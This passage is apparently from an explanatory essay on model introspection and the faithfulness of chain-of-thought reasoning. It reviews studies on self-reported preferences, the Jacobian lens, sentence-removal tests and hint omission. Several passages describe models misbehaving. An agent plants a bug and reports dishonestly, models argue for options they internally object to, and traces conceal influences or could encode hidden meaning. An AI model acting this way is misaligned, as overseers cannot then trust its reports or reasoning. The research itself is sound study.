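where $x_i$ is the machine's score on attribute i, the fraction rescales that score to between 0 and 1, and $p_i$ is a random weight between −100 and 100. Suppose his weights are −100 for noise and −40 for price, and two machines differ only in those respects. If the first is quieter by half the possible range and dearer by the whole of it, it gains 50 points and loses 40, so he picks it.

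The training examples contained pairs of objects and the right choice for each pair, but not the weights. The model couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense either, since another character might well prefer a noisy machine.

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers, using an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a network whose own weights stay fixed. They then calculated which preferences the model's choices implied. They also asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute, a question they had never trained it on. They asked this in separate conversations, so the model couldn't work out the answer from choices it had just made.

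The model learned to choose as intended before it could accurately report the preferences behind its choices. After 1,000 training steps, the preferences implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones, but the preferences it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

Smaller models in the same family, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned to choose about as well, but their reports never became accurate. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models were somewhat opposite to their choices, which Atkinson and colleagues can't explain. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma model reported accurately, without the long delay.

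The delay may have to do with where the network stores the preferences. When the researchers removed the adapter layer by layer, the accurate version depended on layers five or six places earlier than the inaccurate one. The 14-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers, reported its preferences badly when every layer was trainable, but much better when training was confined to the first 10, 15 or 20. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the preferences have to appear early enough in the network for its existing machinery to put them into words.

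### The same weights for choosing and reporting

A correlation of 0.83 between reports and choices doesn't show that the reports are grounded. Training could have left two copies of Samsa's tastes in the network, one that drives the choices and one that supplies the reports. The copies would agree because they came from the same training data, but changing the one that drives the choices would not change the reports.

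To look for a shared cause, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of small adapters. The adapters in each pair learned the same new character from the same data, one on top of the 1,000-step model and the other on top of the 3,000-step model. They kept only pairs in which both adapters chose well (a correlation of at least 0.9) but differed sharply in their reports (below 0.3 for the 1,000-step adapter and above 0.9 for the 3,000-step adapter).

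The researchers then turned each adapter up gradually from off to on and estimated how much each of the adapter's outputs contributed to the model's choices and to its self-reports. This gave two lists of numbers per adapter, which they compared by cosine similarity, a measure that is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Layer 38 mattered most for the self-reports in both groups. For the choices, layer 38 mattered most in the accurate group and layer 49 in the inaccurate group.

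These contributions are estimates, so the researchers also intervened. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched off all but the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the *other* task remained. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover a given share of the effect. We would expect this if the same weights made the model both choose as Samsa would and state his tastes. The test doesn't require anyone to know whether a report is true, or even to understand the report, so in principle it could be used on reports that no one can check against behaviour.

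The evidence distinguishes groups better than individual models. Scores in the two groups overlap, so a low score for one model wouldn't prove that its reports are ungrounded. Atkinson and colleagues mention another possibility, that an accurate reporter with a low score is a "correct confabulator", which gives true reports through a mechanism unrelated to its choices. All the accurate adapters also use one version of the underlying model and all the inaccurate ones use the other, so the 32 pairs alone can't separate the effect of accurate reporting from other differences between the two versions. The setting is also very restricted, since five preferences that simply add up are much easier to report than how a bank's model processes a loan application.

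The reports also describe a general policy, since the model states its weights in a conversation where it hasn't chosen anything. If the policy is simple, that may be enough to explain a single choice. Anyone who knows that Samsa's weight for noise is −100 and has the details of two machines can work out which attribute decided between them. If the bank's model truthfully reported that a poor district counts heavily against applicants and income hardly at all, the refused applicant would know why they were refused. A list of weights would not be enough if the effect of each field depended on the others.

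### Training models to explain themselves

Accurate reporting was a by-product in that experiment, but other researchers have trained for it directly. Li and colleagues, for example, trained models to describe their own internal features. They also compared how well several models could explain the same network, Llama-3.1-8B. They inserted a vector from inside that network into each explainer model in place of a word, and trained the explainer to describe the kind of text that activates the vector.

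The table gives results for vectors the explainers had not seen in training. The middle column gives a judge's rating, out of 100, of how well descriptions of single features matched reference descriptions. The last column covers complete activations, which none of the explainers had trained on. It gives the correlation (times 100) between the activity a description implied and the real activity.

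| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Single features | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, vectors translated beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no translation beforehand | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

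Li and colleagues attribute the model's advantage to privileged access. The model outperforms Qwen3-8B and, on complete activations, the 70-billion-parameter model, but its close relatives do about as well as it does. The advantage seems to come from representing information in the same format, which a model shares with its relatives. The larger model's results also suggest this, since its score on complete activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8 after the researchers fitted a translation between the two models' vectors.

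The researchers also had to give the explainer the vector. Success at this task shows that a model can learn to describe an internal state it is given, but not that it would use the right state when someone asks why it refused a loan.

Another of their tasks is closer to what the loan officer wants. The model has to predict whether its answer to a question would change if part of the input, such as a hint, were removed. A correct prediction is a small causal explanation. But training a model to make these predictions can change how it answers, in which case the explanations it learned describe how it answered before the training. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the original model, without this training, as the one to be explained.

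### Explanations that follow the behaviour

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied what happens to the explanations when the behaviour does change. They used multiple-choice questions with a hint attached, such as "Hint: A". Suppose the original Qwen3-8B answers A with the hint and B without it. The correct explanation is then that removing the hint would change the answer to B. The researchers trained the model on explanations of this kind, and added a penalty for drifting away from its original answers:

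$$\text{loss} = \text{error in the explanations} + \lambda \times \text{drift in the answers}.$$

The penalty reduced the drift but did not eliminate it. On some test questions, the trained model answered B with or without the hint, so the original model's explanation, which said the hint would change the answer, no longer fitted. If training had only taught the model to imitate its training explanations, it should have kept predicting a change. When the original explanation conflicted with the trained model's behaviour, the trained model's prediction matched its own behaviour 79% of the time.

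The figure was 82% when the task was to judge people's conduct in Reddit stories, where the model might be more lenient if the story was told in the first person. It was 63% when the task was to predict whether a user's stated role would affect a refusal. Guo and colleagues call the effect introspective coupling. Training on explanations from a different model that behaved similarly often produced it too.

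Without the penalty, the effect reversed, and the model's explanations fitted an earlier version of the model better than the current one. Guo and colleagues think coupling depends on the training explanations staying roughly true of the model throughout training. Their tests mostly support this, although an experiment with different learning rates gave some evidence against it.

To look for a shared cause, they also took two questions with the same hint, one where the hint changed the answer and one where it didn't, and copied activations from one run into the other, one place in the network at a time. For each place, they measured how far the copy moved the answer and how far it moved the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the coupled model. Almost any model would show some correlation, because both tasks depend on the same question. The baseline, a model trained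 without the penalty, had a correlation of 0.527.

This is better evidence for grounding than a high score would be, because the explanations followed changes in behaviour that nobody had described to the model. The model may be internally working out its answer with and without the hint, much as the officer did with the forms. If so, the method would suit the loan applicant well. However, the questions name the factor to consider, so "Would your answer change without the hint?" is easier to answer than "why?", which requires the model to identify the hint itself.

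A model can also learn to make such predictions and still leave the cause out of its explanations. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words into questions, as in "Jordan *secretly* stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report". A faithful explanation should mention "secretly" if the insertion changed the model's answer, and shouldn't if it didn't. Their score is the correlation between the two, over many examples:

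$$\phi = \mathrm{Corr}(\text{insertion changed the answer},\ \text{explanation mentions it}).$$

A model scores zero if it always mentions the inserted word or never mentions it. Suppose insertions change 20 answers out of 100, and the model mentions the inserted word in 16 of those cases and in 8 of the 80 where the insertion had no effect. Its score is about 0.66.

Supervised training taught two 8-billion-parameter models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had affected them, with correlations above 0.66. But when the models explained an answer in their own words, their explanations still rarely mentioned the influential insertions they could have identified. Reinforcement learning that rewarded explanations for mentioning influential insertions and omitting the rest raised the score from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a dataset the models hadn't trained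 on.

The skill transferred poorly from one kind of insertion to another. One model trained on random words showed slight transfer to phrases that stated the user's opinion, but training on those phrases didn't transfer to random words. The other model showed no transfer in either direction. Cheah and colleagues can't yet explain the difference. The poor transfer suggests that the models learned to disclose a particular kind of influence and gained little general ability to report what had influenced them. A bank that trained its model to disclose the effect of postcodes couldn't assume that it would also disclose the effect of surnames.

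### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

In Li and colleagues' comparison, closely related models explained a model as well as it explained itself. Atkinson and colleagues cite a similar result by Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald, who tested models' judgements about language. Models' advantage in reporting on themselves came largely from similarity between models, so a sufficiently similar model could have given much the same reports.

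Song and colleagues also dispute what should count as introspection. Comsa and Shanahan considered a case in which a language model infers its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, from text it has just written. The temperature helped cause the report, but anybody could draw the same inference from the same text. Song and colleagues therefore count a report as introspection only if the model has access to itself that others lack.

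For the refused applicant, it doesn't matter whether another model could have given the same explanation, as long as it is true. Privileged access matters more as evidence that the model used its internal states. But experiments that intervene on those states, such as those by Guo et al. and Atkinson et al., can show that the report and the behaviour share a cause, whether or not anyone else could have given the same report.

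*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the largest negative result. It altered the internal computation of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Matched trials had no alteration, so a model that always said yes would do no better than guessing. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the probability that a trial with an alteration scored higher than one without was 0.5007, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A statistical test ruled out any advantage greater than 0.15 percentage points.

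The activations contained the information needed to report Ferrara's intervention. A simple classifier applied to them detected the intervention with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, and made no errors at the last layer before the reply. In a third case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but stated lower confidence when its computation had been altered. A model trained to report such alterations correctly identified all 100 altered trials and all 100 unaltered ones, even though some of the alterations were of kinds absent from its training.

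Ferrara concludes that the failure lies between the internal state and the words. That failure is hard to attribute to the architecture, since training removed it. But the result is a reason not to rely on what models of this size report about themselves without that training. All eight models were well below the 32 billion parameters at which accurate reports emerged in Atkinson and colleagues' experiment. A model might also have learned to report the ordinary causes of its answers without being able to detect an artificial change, but nobody has shown that these models can report those causes.

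### The Jacobian lens

A model may be able to put some of its internal states into words but not others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) proposed a way to identify the states a model can put into words, whether or not it does so.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from a small nudge to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The nudge changes the network's final vector at that position and at every later one. A matrix called the Jacobian records the rates of these changes. The researchers averaged it over many positions and 1,000 texts:

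$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

To apply the lens, they multiply an activation by $J_\ell$ and pass the result through the model's normal output step, which gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that this activation, in most contexts, makes the model more likely to produce sooner or later. The averaging is important. In a question about how many legs a spider has, a state that represents the spider pushes the model towards "8", but over many different texts its consistent effect is to make the word "spider" more likely. (The logit lens, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used in their cache experiment, is the special case in which $J_\ell$ changes nothing.)

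The lens assigns each token a direction in the residual stream. In the middle layers, typically about 25 of these directions are active at once. The researchers use the term J-space for the states that can be built by combining a few of these directions. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model named rugby. This alone is weak evidence, because they had chosen these directions for their effect on words. So they also derived concept vectors without using the lens, and split each one into a part inside the J-space, with 6–7% of the variance, and a much larger part outside it. When the two parts were given equal strength, swapping the inside part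 brought the new item into the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part.

The lens also revealed states that the model used but never wrote down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step, swapping that step changed the answer to match 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answers themselves, so the direction for "ant" probably didn't change the answer just by also encoding "6".

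The construction of the lens doesn't guarantee this result. The result means that the state that leads the model to answer 8 could also lead it to say "spider". A report that drew on that state would be grounded. However, the researchers didn't ask the model why it had answered 8, so they showed that a grounded explanation was available, but not that the model would give it.

They also tested whether changing what a model would say about a situation changed its behaviour. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained it only on its replies to those questions. They then tested it without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug, planted one itself and now had to report its progress. The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions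 for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22, but left the untrained model's at 0.25. On a second test, the removal reversed only part of the improvement. Atkinson and colleagues had found an effect in the opposite direction, in which training a model's choices could change its reports.

### What a self-report would leave out

Much of the network's behaviour does not use the J-space. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment with a passage in Spanish. When the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the same language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers also removed the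 ten strongest lens directions at every position over a range of layers. At the heaviest setting, the model became almost unable to answer questions that required an unstated intermediate step, but it classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

An experiment with line lengths bears most directly on explanations. To continue a text with regular line breaks, a model has to keep track of how long the lines are. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. The same swap then changed its answer to 65.

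Suppose someone asked the model why it had broken the line there, and it correctly replied that the line had reached 46 characters. The model would have formed the state behind that reply in order to answer, and changing that state would alter the explanation but not where the model breaks lines. The explanation and the line break would share only an earlier cause, whatever information about the text they both depended on. Whether such a report counts as grounded depends on how much of the process it has to share with the behaviour.

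A model may be limited in the same way in how finely it can describe its own steps. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. The model could perhaps truthfully report that it got 21 first and then doubled it. But if it added 4 and 17 by parallel paths like those for 36 + 59, the lens gives no sign that it could report them, and the schoolbook method would again be the easiest explanation to give.

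A model also does not always state what it could. The researchers found pairs of options between which Sonnet 4.5 had a clear preference, then prefilled its reply with a choice of the less preferred one. The word "BUT" immediately became prominent in the lens. In 88% of cases the model still argued for the prefilled option, so someone reading only the text would have seen a reasoned case and no sign of the objection.

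These models therefore cannot give a complete self-report. The J-space accounts for only a small share of the variance, but that needn't stop the bank's model from naming the postcode as the cause, since one concept can be enough. However, the postcode's effect might be among the things the model does automatically. The Anthropic researchers warn that training could reinforce a bad behaviour until it no longer passes through the J-space, and a model trained on many thousands of past refusals might have learned to penalise poor districts in this way. It may not have, though, since Atkinson and colleagues' largest model learned its preferences entirely from examples and could eventually state them.

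The lens can't settle whether a model's account of a particular refusal shares causes with the refusal itself. It covers only concepts named by a single token, it gives mostly noise in the first third of the network, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its output. An auditor who found "postcode" in that output could test its role by intervention, but finding nothing about districts would prove little about the refusal or about what the model could say.

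## Whether written reasoning produces the answer

An explanation that the bank's model gives after its verdict can't have affected the verdict. A reasoning trace comes before the verdict, so it could be a cause, but researchers disagree about whether it is.

### One pass or many

Some critics argue that a reasoning trace can never cause the answer, because the same forward pass produces both. On this view, the trace and the answer are effects of one hidden computation, so changing the trace wouldn't change the answer.

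They would be right if a transformer printed its whole reply in a single pass. But it needs a new pass for every token:

1. The software runs the model on the loan form. The pass yields probabilities for the next token, and the software draws "This".
2. The software adds "This" to the text and runs the model at the new position. This pass has "This" among its inputs, and it yields "district".
3. The software repeats the step until the text reads "This district has many defaults."
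4. One more pass, with the form and the whole sentence as input, yields the probabilities of "reject" and "approve".

If x is the form, $c_1,\dots,c_T$ are the tokens of the trace and y is the verdict, then

$$c_t \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x, c_1,\dots,c_{t-1}), \qquad y \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x, c_1,\dots,c_T).$$

The trace is an input to the pass that produces the verdict. If the officer changes "many" to "few" in the trace before the last pass and "approve" becomes more likely, the edit caused the difference, because the form is the same in both runs.

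Part of the critics' argument still holds within each pass. The word a pass produces can't affect the computation that chose it, so if the model writes "reject" straight after the form, no written reasoning contributed. The first pass may also determine the verdict before any trace exists, in which case the form causes both the trace and the verdict, as the critics say. And the last pass can bypass the trace, because attention reaches the form directly through the cache. The architecture therefore allows a trace to cause the answer but doesn't guarantee it.

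The critics are also right about text that never goes back into the model. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that OpenAI has not published raw traces since 2024, and that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. In 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question in mathematics, and the company released a summary of the trace that two experts had rewritten with another model's help. The summary may describe the reasoning correctly, but its words were not inputs to the passes that found the proof, so they can't have caused anything in it.

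### Problems that need written steps

For some problems, a model probably can't reach the answer without writing out intermediate steps. Suppose five people each hold a different card and follow a list of instructions for passing the cards around, and the model has to work out who ends up with the ace. If it writes down who holds what after each instruction, every step is easy because it depends only on the last arrangement and the next instruction. Tracking a thousand instructions this way takes about 5,000 tokens, and no single forward pass gets harder as the list grows.

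Without written steps, a transformer has to combine all the instructions in one pass. It could do this in pairs, merging the first two instructions into one, the next two into one, and so on, then merging the results. Each round halves the list, so a thousand instructions take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows with the list, but the number of layers is fixed, so the transformer will run out of layers on a long enough list unless some shortcut solves the problem in a fixed number of rounds.

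Computer scientists use the name TC⁰ for the problems that have such shortcuts. More exactly, circuits can solve these problems with a depth that stays fixed as the input grows, a size that grows only polynomially, and gates that can check whether enough of their inputs are on. A larger class, NC¹, lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The card problem is one of the hardest in NC¹, in the sense that a fixed-depth shortcut for it would yield one for every other problem in the class. Then comes P, which contains everything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time:

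$$\mathsf{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathsf{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathsf{P}.$$

In a single pass, a standard transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. A transformer that can write polynomially many intermediate tokens can solve every problem in P, because it can write out a computer's work one step at a time.

Written steps therefore add power if TC⁰ is smaller than P, and they are necessary for long lists of card instructions if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. Most experts believe both conjectures, but neither has been proved. The second was still open in August 2026, and no proof seems to have appeared by early December, though one could come quickly. On 25 November, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) described a run of AI proofs of old conjectures in complexity theory, including VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠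 NP. He expects a proof of P ≠ NP itself before long. That proof would not settle either conjecture about TC⁰, since P could differ from NP and still equal TC⁰.

One version of the result doesn't depend on a conjecture. If each attention head can read only a single position, a transformer can't compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, unless it writes "odd" or "even" after each digit. But real attention averages over many positions. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) points out that averaging makes transformers stronger, though TC⁰-type limits still apply. It also notes that results like these depend on many such choices, including how the model encodes positions and how precise its numbers are.

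These theorems are about inputs of unlimited length, so they show less about an actual model than they seem to. A 64-layer model has enough layers for the 20 rounds that a million card instructions would take, though it may not have learned the method in training. Written steps start to matter at shorter lengths when each step depends on the one before and there is no known way to merge them, as when a model traces 10,000 steps of a computer program. Rejecting people by postcode takes one lookup, so the theory gives no reason to think that the bank's model needs written steps for it. Newer models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, as Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026.

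### Words that work without being true

A reasoning trace can be necessary for a correct answer even if its text is meaningless. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by Pfau and others in which models solved problems they had previously failed after the researchers added filler tokens such as dots. The models needed special training to benefit fully. Each dot gives the network another position at which to compute, so it can do more computation in parallel.

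Dots can't replace every reasoning trace, though. Each dot is fixed in advance, so it can't carry a result from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next. A transformer with polynomially many dots can still solve only problems in TC⁰. If the conjecture is true, solving a long card problem requires tokens that carry information about the cards.

But the words can carry that information without using their ordinary meanings. Five cards can be arranged in 120 ways, and a network could use 120 unrelated words as its code, writing "river" for one arrangement and "apple" for another. The network would depend on every word, but a reader would learn nothing from them. William Merrill, who worked on the filler-token experiments, told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees that a trace is meaningful.

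A more troubling case is a trace that reads well but is false. Suppose the bank's model writes "The income is too low" whenever the district is poor and "The income is adequate" whenever it is rich, then bases its verdict entirely on that sentence. When the officer edits the sentence, the verdict reverses, so the sentence is a real cause of the verdict. But when the officer instead raises the income on the form to 90,000, the model still writes that the income is too low. An investigator therefore has to run two experiments, changing the trace to see whether the answer depends on it, and changing the form to see whether the trace depends on the facts it mentions.

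Ordinary training can produce models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reach their answers. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta that he doubts that reinforcement learning, the usual way to train reasoning models, encourages faithful reasoning traces at all. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a misleading trace that leads to the right answer receives the same reward as an accurate one. Quanta also describes work from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory in which replacing correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not harm a model's performance on a formal reasoning task.

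### Removing one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested whether models' answers depend on individual sentences of their written reasoning. They collected this reasoning from 16 models on up to six tasks, including classifying film reviews and solving school mathematics problems, and removed one sentence at a time. A model's necessity score is the percentage of removals that changed its answer. They also gave the model each sentence alone, and its sufficiency score is the percentage of sentences that led to the original answer.

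| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Mathematics: necessity | Mathematics: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of these models write decorative traces, and that o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 reason genuinely because their developers trained them on reasoning tasks with reinforcement learning. In their view, writing more before answering isn't enough. Grok-4's necessity score on reviews was 1.4% with its reasoning mode and 7.2% without it. But they don't know how xAI trained Grok-4, and they classified it by its behaviour, so it isn't independent support for their theory.

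The highest scores are also hard to believe. Film reviews in this test are either positive or negative, so a model guessing at random from one sentence would match its original answer about half the time. o4-mini matched it 1.6% of the time, most likely because it often gave no usable answer to the edited prompts. The researchers may also have counted missing answers as changed answers when they removed a sentence. Kimi-K2.5's results may have a similar problem. It classified only 3% of reviews correctly when told to answer directly, and Basu and Chakraborty infer that it can't do the task without a reasoning trace. They tried three versions of the instruction to rule out a formatting problem, but a score so far below chance still suggests one.

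The low necessity scores are more trustworthy, because unusable answers would have raised them, but they still don't show that a model ignored its trace. If two sentences each say that the reviewer was bored, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both might change the answer. Backup components cause the same problem. On mathematics, Kimi-K2.5 answered 2% of problems correctly without a trace and 96% with one, yet almost no single sentence was necessary. Even if a formatting problem inflated that gain, a trace could matter as a whole even when no single sentence does.

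Models' answers depend much more on their written reasoning when the task is hard. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* describes experiments in which researchers deleted parts of reasoning traces or inserted mistakes. Accuracy fell sharply on hard benchmarks but hardly changed on easy ones, even when they deleted the entire trace. Basu and Chakraborty found something similar with reviews they wrote themselves. When a review contained a single cue, removing a sentence changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time. When it contained conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, the answer changed 35% of the time. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate rose from 8% to 28%.

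Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary did little to make the steps matter to its answer. The model wrote more steps, but its necessity score was 15.4%, against 14.1% with the usual prompt.

### Editing a structured trace

When researchers edit free-text reasoning, they can't be sure what answer should follow. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate steps into the answer. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight items true or false, each worth a set number of points, and then reports the total. If the researchers flip an item, only one new total is correct.

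They ran 12 models on four such tasks. Write m for the model's own intermediate steps, m* for the edited ones, C for the rule, and y and y* for the answers the model gives with each. The main score is the proportion of cases in which

$$C(m) = y \quad\text{and}\quad C(m^*) = y^*.$$

On three of the four tasks, this score averaged roughly 20 points lower than the proportion of cases that met the first condition alone. Somov and colleagues conclude that intermediate steps influence these models but don't reliably determine their answers.

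Some of that gap may be simple error. A model that always relied on the marked items but added them up correctly only 80% of the time would meet both conditions in about 64% of cases if its mistakes were independent, leaving a 16-point gap without any unfaithfulness. Comparing the two conditions separately is more informative. Qwen-3 32B's total agreed with its own marks 85% of the time and with edited marks 86% of the time, so it seems to have followed the marks on this task whether or not they had been edited.

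When the largest model, Qwen3-235B, traced a short computer program and then predicted the output, its answer agreed with its own trace 74% of the time, but with an edited trace only 17% of the time. The program was still in the prompt, so the model could disregard the planted error and work out the correct output, which a user might prefer. This shows that the model had another way to reach the answer, but not that it ignored its own trace in the original run.

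A loan officer who corrects the field "adequate income" from "no" to "yes" expects the verdict to change accordingly, but the models in this study followed corrections less often than they followed planted errors. Stronger instructions helped a little, and training the models to respect edits helped much more. Most of the problem also disappeared when the model passed its intermediate steps to an external program that applied the rule. This result favours a design in which a language model only fills in named fields and a small fixed rule determines the verdict from them.

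### Text written after the answer has settled

A model may settle on its answer early in a reasoning trace, leaving the rest of the trace with no purpose. To find when this happens, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, ran nine open models on seven reasoning benchmarks and split each trace into steps. After each step, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer from the model's internal layers. They counted the model as committed once this probability passed 0.3, and compared that with whether the text had stated the answer yet.

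The internal reading and the written reasoning agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the about 168,000 mismatches, the internal reading stayed almost constant while the model kept writing what looked like deliberation. The researchers call these steps confabulated, but add that the label describes the timing and that the steps might do something their measure misses, such as checking.

To find out, they replaced the text of such steps with other text. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, well within chance, whereas replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps lowered it more. When they cut traces short, accuracy was 7.8 points higher if they cut at one of these steps than if they cut at a random step in the same trace. Because these experiments changed the text itself, they are good evidence that much of it had no effect on the answer.

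These results don't show that the whole trace had no effect on the answer. A random cut can fall before the model has finished the work. Such cuts do more harm, which suggests that the earlier steps contributed to the answer. The measure also tracks only the correct answer, so it can't show when a model settled on a wrong one. All nine models have between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

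The amount of idle text also depends on the problem. Li, Yang and colleagues cite Goodfire's *reasoning theater*, which found that models commit early mainly on easier tasks, and they note that on some harder tasks models do change their answer partway through. In their own data, however, traces improved accuracy most where the text and the internal reading differed most. The correlation was −0.42 and came largely from one planning benchmark. There, the trace can lead the model to its answer and still mislead a reader about when the model reached it.

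### Omission or unfaithfulness

Barez and colleagues deny that traces are explanations. They argue that a faithful trace must have sound steps, that the answer must depend on those steps, and that the trace must disclose everything relevant that caused the answer. Ordinary traces often fail the last requirement. Turpin and others, whom they cite, arranged a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their traces never mentioned the pattern. When other researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

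Barez and colleagues also argue from the architecture that a trace can capture at most one of the many paths a transformer computes along at once, because a trace is a single sequence of sentences. This doesn't follow, since a sequence of sentences can describe a parallel process. "I estimated the total at about 92 and separately worked out that it ends in 5" describes two parallel paths in one sentence, and it would have been a fair description of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. A short text does have to leave things out. Barez and colleagues themselves say that it remains open whether the barrier is fundamental.

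In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint experiments confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A trace compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so omitting one factor doesn't prove that the rest is wrong. They repeated the experiments with three small models and three kinds of hint: a remark that a Stanford professor favours some answer, a label in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking an option. When the hint changed the answer, at least 80% of traces failed to mention it, as in earlier work. In one of their further tests on those traces, they replaced the entire trace with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so in those cases the trace had affected the answer despite omitting the hint. The figure was 60% for one model with the black squares.

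Their argument from repeated sampling is weaker. They generated many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. If c of n traces mention it, the estimate for that question is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

When the hint was the professor's remark, one model's score came close to 90% with 16 traces. Occasional, random honesty would produce such a rise. If each trace had an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 did so would be $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. Zaman and Srivastava rule out this explanation and take the rise as a sign that the models often leave the hint out for lack of space. The score barely rose for the metadata and the black squares, as one would expect if almost no trace ever mentions them. The loan applicant also receives only one trace rather than the best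 of 16.

Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can change an answer. Let x be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, c and $c_h$ the traces the model writes for each, and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\,], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,].$$

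Suppose a model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.10 when it sees no hint. If adding the hint but keeping the trace written without it raises the probability to 0.40, the direct effect is 0.30. If leaving out the hint but inserting the trace written with it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.45, the indirect effect is 0.35, and the trace carries the hint's influence even though it never mentions the hint.

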